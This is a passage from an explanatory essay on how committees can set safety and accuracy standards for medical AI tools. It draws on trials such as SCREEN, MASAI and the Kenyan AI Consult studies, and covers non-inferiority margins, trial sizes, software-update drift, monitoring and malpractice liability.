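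A much larger randomised trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It is indirect evidence about AI, but it shows how alerts can affect a ward. According to Critical Care Reviews, five Saudi hospitals switched their wards in stages from silent alerts to visible ones, and the trial included 60,055 patients. With visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died, compared with 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic and the later, visible-alert periods had more COVID patients. The 15% benefit therefore depends on the statistical model being right.

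### What unnecessary treatment does

Mainz and colleagues' second condition rests on their claim that antibiotics and intravenous fluids have "no significant side effects" for individual patients, which is too strong. In the SCREEN trial, patients on wards with visible alerts had 30% higher odds of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment. The pandemic may explain some of this, and new drug-resistant bacteria were less common with alerts. *Precision antimicrobials* cites a study of 1,995 pneumonia patients that linked broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria, to higher mortality and found antibiotic-related adverse events in 17.5%. Doctors tend to give these drugs to sicker patients, which may explain some of the higher mortality even after statistical adjustment.

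Specialists have also become more cautious about antibiotics. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, Hallie Prescott, lead author of the 2026 international sepsis guidelines, says "we haven't really thought about the off-target effects of antibiotics before".

Unnecessary treatment can cancel the benefit of an alert even if it rarely kills. Of the same 1,000 patients, 20 were correctly flagged. If a tenth of people with sepsis die, two of those 20 would have died. If the alert brings treatment forward by three hours, then at 8% an hour it prevents about 0.4 of those deaths. If staff treated all 97 false alarms, the alert would cause more deaths than it prevented once treatment killed more than about 1 in 240 of them. Antibiotics are probably safer than that for most people, but the margin is much narrower than "no significant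 side effects" implies, and it shrinks further if the alert saves minutes instead of hours. Having a clinician examine patients before treating them reduces the harm, because many of the 97 would then never receive the drugs.

Doctors also raise many false alarms. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* cites a study of 2,579 patients with suspected sepsis in which only 43% of those given antibiotics were likely to have had an infection. A committee that counts unnecessary antibiotics against the tool should also count those that doctors already prescribe.

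In the same review, the evidence for the first condition is weaker for some patients. Among nearly 50,000 patient encounters in New York, each hour of delay made no significant difference to mortality in patients who didn't need drugs to raise their blood pressure. Treatment is most urgent in septic shock, when blood pressure falls dangerously low, but these patients' illness is often the easiest to see. An early alert could still help by preventing shock, but a committee can't apply the 8% figure to everyone the tool flags. The argument from speed is therefore sound in principle but unproven for the example Mainz and colleagues chose.

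### Whether savings can pay for missed cases

The argument from cost is that health services have limited money, so a cheaper tool frees some of it to help other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite a study estimating that Singapore could save about $15 million a year by 2050 if AI replaced people in diabetic eye screening. That study assumed no loss of accuracy, so patients would not get worse screening in exchange for the savings. The decision is harder if the cheaper tool misses more cases.

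A hypothetical service screens 100,000 people a year. An AI tool costs $20 less per person than the current staff, saving $2 million, but its extra misses lead to four more deaths. To offset those deaths, the service must spend the savings on something that prevents at least one death per $500,000. If the tool also raises 4,000 more false alarms, each requiring a $200 specialist visit, only $1.2 million is left, and the service must prevent a death for every $300,000. If it uses the money to reduce a deficit, it may prevent none. Mainz and colleagues accept that savings justify lower accuracy only when they produce a net gain in health, so a committee should ask where the money will go before it approves the tool, and check afterwards that it went there.

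Using a less accurate tool may be unfair even if it does more good than harm overall. Mainz and colleagues describe a cheap tool that misses slightly more gastric cancers, with the savings going to better treatment for the much larger number of people who break an ankle. Act utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the most total welfare, would accept this if the ankle patients' total gain outweighed the harm from the missed cancers. Many other philosophers would not, because they think no number of small benefits can make up for a few people's deaths. They would, for example, save one person's life rather than spare a billion people a slight headache.

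Mainz and colleagues don't take sides, but reply that their argument still works when a service accepts lower accuracy for a milder disease in order to treat a more serious one better. This limit is sensible, but it concedes much of their original claim, since they set out to defend less accurate tools for deadly diseases. Under this limit, the savings from a less accurate gastric cancer tool would have to go to patients with an about equally serious disease.

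The objection is weakest when the savings go back to the same patients. Suppose the same budget pays for either one specialist examination that finds 90 of 100 cases or two AI tests that each find 80. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, the two tests together would find 96 cases. But a tool often makes the same mistake twice. If the second test missed 15 of the 20 cases the first one missed, the two would find only 85, and patients would be better off with the specialist. The two AI tests find more cases than the specialist only if the second catches more than half of what the first one missed.

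### Clinics with few doctors

Cost and speed matter most where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care after three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them a tool called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read the warning when the signal is red, but still makes the decision.

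*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits, some with the tool and some without. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which implies that reviewers found such errors in roughly a third of visits without it, so current care left a lot of room for improvement. But the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. When staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The research team included staff from Penda and OpenAI.

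A randomised trial followed, the Kenyan study that Ranji cites as a warning about better process scores. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 103 clinical officers, assigned to work with or without AI Consult, and 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, including one where 585 of 675 patients saw an officer without the tool. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

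Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 918 mostly or definitely safe. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. That may be one reason the tool did so little for patients. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day". A trial of this size would not reliably detect a benefit that rare, or an equally rare harm.

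The model cost about four cents per patient. If the trial's central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, that is $8 for each failure prevented, not counting the cost of building the tool and supporting the staff who use it. If the true effect is zero, the money does not improve recovery, although spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

Neither study directly supports a lower standard, because neither tested a less accurate replacement for clinicians. But the trial shows that clinics with few doctors can enrol nearly 10,000 patients in under three months and follow up almost all of them. This would be harder at a rural public clinic than at Penda, a private urban network with electronic records. Still, a shortage of doctors is a weak reason for using a tool that nobody has tested on similar patients.

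### The objection that poor patients get worse medicine

If committees accept less accurate tools only where doctors are scarce, those tools will mostly go to poor patients. These patients would have software that a richer hospital had rejected, while richer patients would see doctors who use AI.

In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) examine the case for lower standards and defend a "local" standard, which depends on the setting where people will use the tool. Developers mostly build medical AI for places with plenty of experts, where people expect it to be at least as explainable as an expert's decision. Applying that rule everywhere could deny a tool to the patients who need it most. As Freyer and colleagues summarise the argument, better access to care may justify adapting to local standards until access to experts is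 equal.

Giving up accuracy is more serious than giving up explanation. A correct diagnosis helps a patient even if nobody can explain it, but a wrong one may not help at all. Still, the argument for accepting a tool that can't explain its diagnoses also applies to a less accurate tool, if it improves on local care. Suppose a region's clinicians miss 20 of every 100 serious cases, a tool misses 12, and specialists in the capital miss 5. If a committee rejected the tool for the sake of equality because it didn't match the specialists, the region's clinicians would go on missing 20, and the gap between the region and the capital would be wider than with the tool.

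This reply fails if the tool displaces something better. If the same money could train the region's clinicians to miss only 10 cases, the tool that misses 12 is the worse choice, even though it beats current care. The reply also depends on the tool missing no more than 12 cases in that region. Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models are trained mostly on data from rich countries and may be poorly suited to local diseases and resources. Errors can also do more harm in a remote clinic, because a patient who walked for hours to get there and was wrongly sent home may not return for months, while a patient in Boston can come back the next day. A local standard can therefore be stricter in some respects than the one for a city hospital.

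Poor clinics don't necessarily have to use inferior software, because a model, unlike a specialist, can work in Boston and Nairobi at the same time. At four cents a patient, the model's price is not the main obstacle. Poor clinics lack staff to examine patients, check the tool's advice and treat whatever it finds. The lower standard may then mean letting good software work with less supervision, and a committee can restore that supervision as staff arrive.

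## Turning the judgement into a required number

Once a committee has decided how safe an AI tool must be, it must express that decision as a number a trial can test. It can set a fixed threshold, require the tool to be worse than the comparator by no more than a stated margin (non-inferiority), or require it to be better (superiority). The choice depends on what the committee thinks a health service owes its patients.

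| Requirement | What the data must rule out | View it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A harm rate above a set figure | Every patient deserves a minimum level of safety, whatever doctors achieve |
| Non-inferiority | A harm rate that exceeds the comparator's by the margin or more | AI and doctors should meet about the same standard, and other benefits can make up for a small shortfall |
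| Superiority | A harm rate as high as the comparator's | A new tool must improve on current care |

Data rule out a result when the whole 95% confidence interval is on the safe side of that result. A safe tool can therefore fail any of these tests if there is too little evidence about it.

The term "non-inferior" can be misleading. A committee that lets an officially "non-inferior" tool do up to 50% more harm than doctors is holding it to a lower standard than doctors.

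### The Swedish mammography trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to screening with Transpara, software that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. In the software group, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Radiologists still decided which women to recall, so the trial can't show how the software would perform alone.

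The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't find and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial would succeed if the rate with AI was "not more than 20% larger" than without it. The researchers chose this margin with radiologists' workload in mind. If a tenth of mammograms need two readings and the rest need one, radiologists do 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200.

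*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. On these results, AI would pass a standard that requires ruling out an increase of more than 18%, but fail one that requires showing a reduction.

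| Test | Ratio the data must rule out | Highest plausible ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, 20% margin | 1.20 | 1.18 | Pass |
| Non-inferiority, 10% margin | 1.10 | 1.18 | Fail |
| Superiority | 1.00 | 1.18 | Fail |

The trial used the 20% margin and passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and two more in the AI group would have raised the highest plausible ratio to about 1.21, just over the margin. Failing the superiority test doesn't show that AI was no better, and the best estimate is still a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

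Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference, but this doesn't prove superiority. The rate of interval cancers is better evidence of how much harm AI prevented. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many interval cancers follow. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If AI had found those 76 extra cancers and there had still been 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%. Some of the 76 women probably benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have had cancers that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have harmed them.

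### Who decides how much worse is acceptable

MASAI's margin, a fifth of 1.76 per 1,000, allows about 350 extra interval cancers for every million women screened. In return, radiologists would do about 900,000 fewer readings. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good trade. It depends partly on what the radiologists do with the time saved.

Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, suggest that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name for non-inferiority trials, and ask to whom the inferiority is acceptable. Two critics argued in 2007 that such trials are always unethical because they expose patients to possible harm without offering a better main outcome. Willems and colleagues reply that patients often accept a slightly higher risk in exchange for fewer side effects or less burden.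 They think this can justify even a trial with a mortality end point, provided the other benefits are proven and large enough for the participants.

This condition is harder for an AI tool to meet than for a drug with milder side effects. The patient who takes the drug gets both the extra risk and the milder side effects. When AI saves radiologists' time, a woman whose cancer is missed is harmed, while the benefit may go to another patient or to the hospital's budget. Willems and colleagues accept that lower cost and wider access can be good reasons for a non-inferiority trial, though here too the savings have to reach patients.

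Willems and colleagues found that most trial protocols copied the margin from earlier studies or didn't justify it. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends that patients, clinicians and researchers agree on the margin in advance, and that it be smaller for death than for less serious outcomes. Patients' answers will depend on how the question is worded. Willems and colleagues are involved in a trial of treatment without an implanted defibrillator, in which the researchers would accept an annual death rate of about 5.26% instead of 4.75%. That increase can be described as half a percentage point or as 11%. Wording also affects surveys of the error rates people would accept, so a committee should present both figures.

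A very small margin can also do harm, because it favours existing care. With a 10% margin, MASAI would have failed, and hospitals might have kept the older arrangement even though it had the higher rate of interval cancers.

A poorly run trial can make a worse tool look acceptable. *Through the looking glass* explains that a superiority trial that can't detect real differences will usually fail, while a non-inferiority trial with the same weakness may pass. Participants who switch treatments create this problem by making the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. In AI trials, some clinicians don't follow the tool's advice, as happened in the Kenyan trial, and others may consult a chatbot when they are supposed to work without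 one. Researchers should therefore record how often clinicians follow the tool's advice, and a committee should distrust a finding of "no worse" if clinicians rarely followed it.

### The thresholds for IDx-DR

The company behind IDx-DR discussed its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA before the agency authorised the software in 2018. The trial formally had to show that sensitivity was above 75%. Ophthalmologists' best average in earlier studies was 73%, so even this fixed threshold in effect required the software to outperform specialists. Abràmoff and colleagues say the targets reflected the number of patients the trial expected to enrol as well as the regulator's requirements, so they weren't purely a judgement about safety.

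A fixed threshold also needs a rule for patients who get no answer from the tool. In the trial, IDx-DR could not get usable images from 33 people, ten of whom had the disease.

| Treatment of the ten patients | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 173 of 198 | 87.4% |
| Counted as missed | 173 of 208 | 83.2% |
| Counted as found, because the clinic refers them | 183 of 208 | 88.0% |

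How the trial counts patients without a usable image determines whether the software reaches 85%. The problem also arises in ordinary use. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that sensitivity and specificity fell when researchers included these patients. A committee should set the counting rule before the trial and count these patients as found only if clinics refer them in practice.

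### How many patients a trial needs

Serious harm is often rare, so it takes a very large trial to show that a tool doesn't cause more of it. If the tool and the comparator are in fact equally safe, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² / *δ*²

Here *p* is the rate of harm in both groups and *δ* is the margin. Setting *z*<sub>α</sub> to 1.96 gives a tool that is worse by exactly the margin a 2.5% chance of passing. Setting *z*<sub>β</sub> to 0.84 gives a tool as safe as the comparator an 80% chance of passing.

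The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between the two groups' harm rates, which is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To pass, a tool's measured result must be at least 1.96 standard errors better than the margin. For an equally safe tool to pass 80% of the time, the margin must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. Solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose doctors seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000 and the committee will accept at most 0.5 more per 1,000. Then

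*n* = 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 2.8² / 0.0005² ≈ 63,000

The trial needs about 63,000 patients in each group, or 126,000 in all. The table shows how the number changes with the outcome and the margin.

| Outcome with current care | Margin | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 cases missed | 5 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious harm to 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 63,000 |
| Serious harm to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 in 1,000 | 250,000 |
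| Serious harm to 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 630,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the size of the trial, and a margin of zero would require an infinitely large one. So even a committee that wants exactly equal safety has to tolerate some possible shortfall.

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a more general formula that allows the two groups to have different rates. The formula assumes that neither rate is close to 0% or 100%, so its results for rare harms are approximate. Suppose a tool harms 0.8 patients per 1,000 and doctors harm 1. Showing that the tool is no worse than doctors, with a margin of 0.5 per 1,000, takes about 29,000 patients per group, while showing that it is better takes about 350,000. A committee that insists on proof of superiority for rare harms may therefore in effect ban a tool that is 20% safer than doctors.

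*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that both kinds of trial should be designed around the smallest difference that patients and clinicians consider important, which would make the trials similar in size. But a committee that set this difference at 0.5 serious injuries per 1,000 patients would be treating a reduction of 0.2 per 1,000 as unimportant, even though it would prevent 2,000 serious injuries among ten million patients.

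For MASAI's margin, the formula gives about 220,000 women per group if screening with and without AI leads to equal rates of interval cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports actual group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872. At that size, an AI system that was equally good would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. MASAI passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

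### When a trial finds no harm

A manufacturer may report that its tool harmed nobody in testing. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the trial can't rule out rates below that, a result known as the rule of three. If none of 1,000 patients were harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, three times the doctors' rate in the earlier example.

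*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to groups within a trial. If a tool harms none of 3,000 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,000 overall. If only 150 of them were over 85, the limit for that age group is 1 in 50. IDx-DR detected the disease in all 16 trial participants with the most advanced form, but with so few patients, it could still miss about 17% of such cases.

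The rule assumes that staff record all the harm that occurs. If they record only half of it, a trial with no recorded harm can't rule out rates below about 6/*n*.

### What an average can hide

A tool can meet a strict requirement on average and still be dangerous for some patients. Suppose doctors miss 5% of skin cancers in every group of patients. A tool misses 4% in patients with white skin, who make up 95% of cancer patients, and 14% in patients with darker skin. Its average is 4.5%, so it appears safer than doctors, but it would be nearly three times as likely as a doctor to miss a cancer in a patient with darker skin.

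A committee can set a separate limit for each group, but testing each limit requires enough patients from that group. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a trial that recruits people as they arrive must be 20 times as large as a trial of that group alone to study it equally well. Researchers can reduce the total by recruiting more people from the group. Until they have enough, the committee can keep clinician review for those patients.

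Averages can also hide how serious the errors are. Gommers and colleagues partly addressed this by reporting the types of interval cancer as well as the number. They found 38 larger tumours with AI and 48 without. AI therefore does not seem to have missed more of the dangerous cancers, although the trial wasn't designed to test that difference.

A tool can also do better than doctors on one measure and worse on another. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* studied DERM, a tool that assesses images of suspicious skin lesions, at a hospital in north-west England. DERM detected 95.3% of cancers and dermatologists 88.5%, a statistically significant difference. But only 46.5% of the lesions DERM flagged were cancer, compared with 62.1% of those the dermatologists flagged. DERM would pass a superiority test on missed cancers, but a committee that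 also cared about unnecessary appointments and biopsies might reject it. One solution is to require a tool to be non-inferior on every important measure and superior on at least one.

### How repeated margins add up

Suppose a committee allows a new tool to make up to 10% more serious errors than the doctors it replaces. Later it allows a second tool to make up to 10% more than the first, and a third to make up to 10% more than the second. If the doctors made 100 serious errors a year, the three tools could make 110, 121 and 133. Each tool would pass its test, but the third could make 33% more serious errors than the doctors did.

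Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, and it also threatens medical devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that it can happen when researchers compare new stents or artificial valves only with the previous generation. Software makes the problem worse because manufacturers can update it often.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a manufacturer that repeatedly updates a diagnostic tool. The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the manufacturer alternating which measure got worse. Any single update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A regulator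 that compared each update only with the latest approved version let both measures decline substantially.

Comparing every update with the original version instead would let a tool lose improvements it had gained. If updates reduce its misses from 12 per 100 to 6, a later version that misses 12 would still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period, because repeated testing gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. In their simulations, these stricter policies controlled the decline and still approved most useful improvements.

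Those results assume that the patient population stays much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) extends the work to populations that change, where earlier results are a weaker guide to how a new version will perform.

According to Innolitics' *K213037* (2022), the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR as substantially equivalent to version 2.0, based on data reused from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, almost the same as in 2018. But a company that tests many versions on the same patients may choose one that happens to suit those patients. Feng and colleagues avoid this by using only data collected after a version is ready for testing.

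Trial evidence also applies to a particular software version, which in MASAI was Transpara 1.7. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. The update therefore seems safe, but it may not further reduce interval cancers, which were MASAI's main outcome.

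For separate products, the simplest protection is to keep the original comparator. If the doctors harmed 100 patients and the margin is 10%, every later tool should harm no more than 110. A committee could also lower the limit whenever a better tool becomes available, so patients don't lose the improvement.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Few trials are large enough to detect rare harms, so a committee usually has to approve a tool before anyone knows how often it causes them. The committee can compensate by making the approval temporary. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, did this for DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). The guidance lets hospitals use the tool for three years while the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence. The company must confirm each year that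 this work is on track, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it isn't.

DERM can discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing their images. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider having a clinician check the results at first, then let DERM work autonomously once they have confidence in how they use it. For patients with black or brown skin, the check should continue for all three years, because few of the cases so far come from these patients. NICE's committee first recommended only more research. Its later decision to allow use seems reasonable, since about 120,000 people a year were waiting more than 28 days to learn whether they had skin cancer, and a delay would have left DERM's performance in everyday use just as uncertain.

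Outcomes for patients the tool clears are the hardest thing to monitor. Most of these patients don't have a biopsy, so a missed melanoma may go undetected for months or years. MASAI needed about two years of follow-up to count its interval cancers. A health service can similarly check discharged patients against later cancer diagnoses, but it has to set up the link between those records before it starts using the tool.

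A withdrawal rule also needs a number. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives a target of 95% sensitivity for melanoma and reports that DERM achieved 97% on 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025. That is about 80 melanomas a month, of which DERM missed two or three. Suppose the health service paused autonomous use whenever DERM missed seven or more of a month's 80 melanomas. If sensitivity stayed at 97%, chance alone would trigger a pause about once every eight years. If it fell to 90%, each month would have about a 70% chance of triggering a pause, once the missed cases came to light.

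A stricter rule would catch a decline sooner but cause more unnecessary pauses, so deciding how strict to make it involves the same kind of ethical choice as setting the margin. A single hospital might see only three melanomas a month, far too few for such a rule to work, so someone has to combine the results nationally. NHS England plans to set up an independent group to advise on which data hospitals should collect.

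A tool that misses its target may still be worth keeping in use. If DERM's sensitivity fell to 92%, it would miss the company's target but still detect more cancers than the dermatologists in the north-west England study did. Withdrawing it could mean more missed cancers and longer waits. A better first response would be to restore the clinician's check for every patient while someone investigates. Utah's review thresholds for AI prescription renewals also tie the amount of human checking to a tool's record.

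A fault that is injuring patients requires a faster response. The hospital should name someone who can stop the tool the same day without the manufacturer's agreement. It also needs enough trained staff to take over the work, or it will have to choose between using a tool it knows to be unsafe and leaving patients without care.

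## What doctors, the public and the law demand

A committee that has chosen a safety margin still has to deal with patients who may want a stricter one, doctors who worry about lawsuits, and regulators with their own rules. Surveys suggest that both patients and doctors want AI to make fewer errors than people do. Regulators don't generally require that, but they usually demand more proof for software than for a doctor.

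### How many errors people would accept

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) ran the best survey so far, in Sweden, and report it in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. In 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need referral, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, the researchers gave the current human performance and asked how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss or refer unnecessarily.

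| Chest pain | Emergencies missed, per 100 | Unnecessary referrals, per 100 patients who don't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 16 | 66 |
| Limit for AI set by physicians | 5 | 50 |
| Limit for AI set by the public | 0 | 50 |

The nurse has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 34%. Physicians wanted 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity from AI, and the public wanted 100% and 50%. Both groups also demanded that AI outperform humans in the other two tasks.

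A tool that missed 8 emergencies and made 55 unnecessary referrals would do better than the nurse on both counts but still fail both groups' requirements. If a health service with 1,000 such emergencies a year rejected the tool for that reason, its nurses would miss 160 of them, 80 more than the tool would have missed.

An earlier Danish survey found a similar gap, though on much weaker evidence. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe how a Copenhagen hospital started using software to diagnose knee arthritis from X-rays. The software got the first patient wrong, and the team was surprised by how sceptical this made them. At a morning conference in February 2022, they asked colleagues, including secretaries, what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The average answers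 from 44 staff were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

The team had excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant. The staff's 6.8% limit for AI was also unrealistic. In earlier research, people disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of these X-rays and the software did so on 13%, so neither would have met that limit.

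In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% said that AI used to support diagnosis must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist.

### What it costs to miss nothing

Diagnostic software typically flags everyone who scores above a threshold, and lowering the threshold to catch more sick people also flags more healthy ones. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that software that labelled every patient ill would miss no illness but would be unusable.

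When makers try to eliminate misses, their tools can end up flagging most of the patients who don't have the condition. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested software that looks for heart attacks, using two thresholds on the same 5,031 patients. The low threshold caught 97.6% of heart attacks and missed 23, but only 14% of patients scored below it. The published figures imply that it cleared only about 17% of the patients who weren't having a heart attack. The high threshold cleared 88% of those patients but caught only about half of the heart attacks.

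The same thing happens with chest X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites studies in which software reached a sensitivity above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. Such software would flag between 3,300 and 7,200 of every 10,000 normal X-rays as abnormal. If radiologists have to read all of those, the software saves them much less time, and the false alarms may bias their readings.

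Better software can reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms, so the Swedish physicians' demand for 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity isn't absurd. But no trial could confirm the 100% sensitivity the public demands. Even if a tool caught all 3,000 emergencies in a trial, by the rule of three it could still miss as many as about 1 in 1,000 in later use.

### Whether these preferences justify a stricter bar

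The surveys describe a double standard, but they don't show that it is justified. Respondents could ask for fewer misses without giving anything up. Someone who wrote "zero" might still choose a tool that misses 8 emergencies over a nurse who misses 16, if those were the only options. A better survey would offer that choice and state how long the patient would wait for each.

Distrust may also explain some of the gap. Few of the Swedish respondents had much trust in AI. Just over seven in ten physicians had tried a chatbot, but few used one for clinical decisions. If people ask for a wide safety margin because they doubt the test results, a committee should respond with better evidence, since lowering the permitted error rate wouldn't reassure people who don't believe the measured rate.

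Still, a committee shouldn't ignore what people want, because patients bear the risk and may avoid a service they distrust. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that developers currently set most performance targets, often without knowing what users prefer. It adds that even a modestly accurate tool can be worthwhile if it saves work or lets more people get care.

I would rely on the public's answers most when deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. This is a question of values, which patients can answer at least as well as engineers. But a missed heart attack is equally bad whoever misses it, so the committee should apply the same trade-off to the nurse.

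### How malpractice law treats AI advice

A court hearing a malpractice claim decides whether the doctor met the standard of care in one case, without comparing the doctor's error rate with the software's. In the United States, a jury usually makes this decision after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive.

Legal scholars at first expected liability law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an analysis of eight scenarios, which concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care. A doctor who gave an unusual dose because software recommended it would therefore risk liability, even if the software was usually right.

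Experiments with potential jurors suggest that the risk is smaller than this implies. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories about a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice and harms a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. In its story, a woman with ovarian cancer gets worse after chemotherapy. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

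| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.29 points. The AI's support therefore partly protected doctors who departed from usual practice, and those who did so against its advice received the lowest ratings. German adults cared more about the standard dose. German physicians, who stand in for the court's experts, were more lenient overall.

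All the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought the doctor had acted reasonably. The analysis left out nearly half of the US participants, mainly people who didn't finish or failed attention checks. The experiment also used only one story, about a choice between two doses, where careful doctors might differ. Jurors may be harsher when a doctor misses something on a scan that the AI found.

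### When AI finds what the doctor missed

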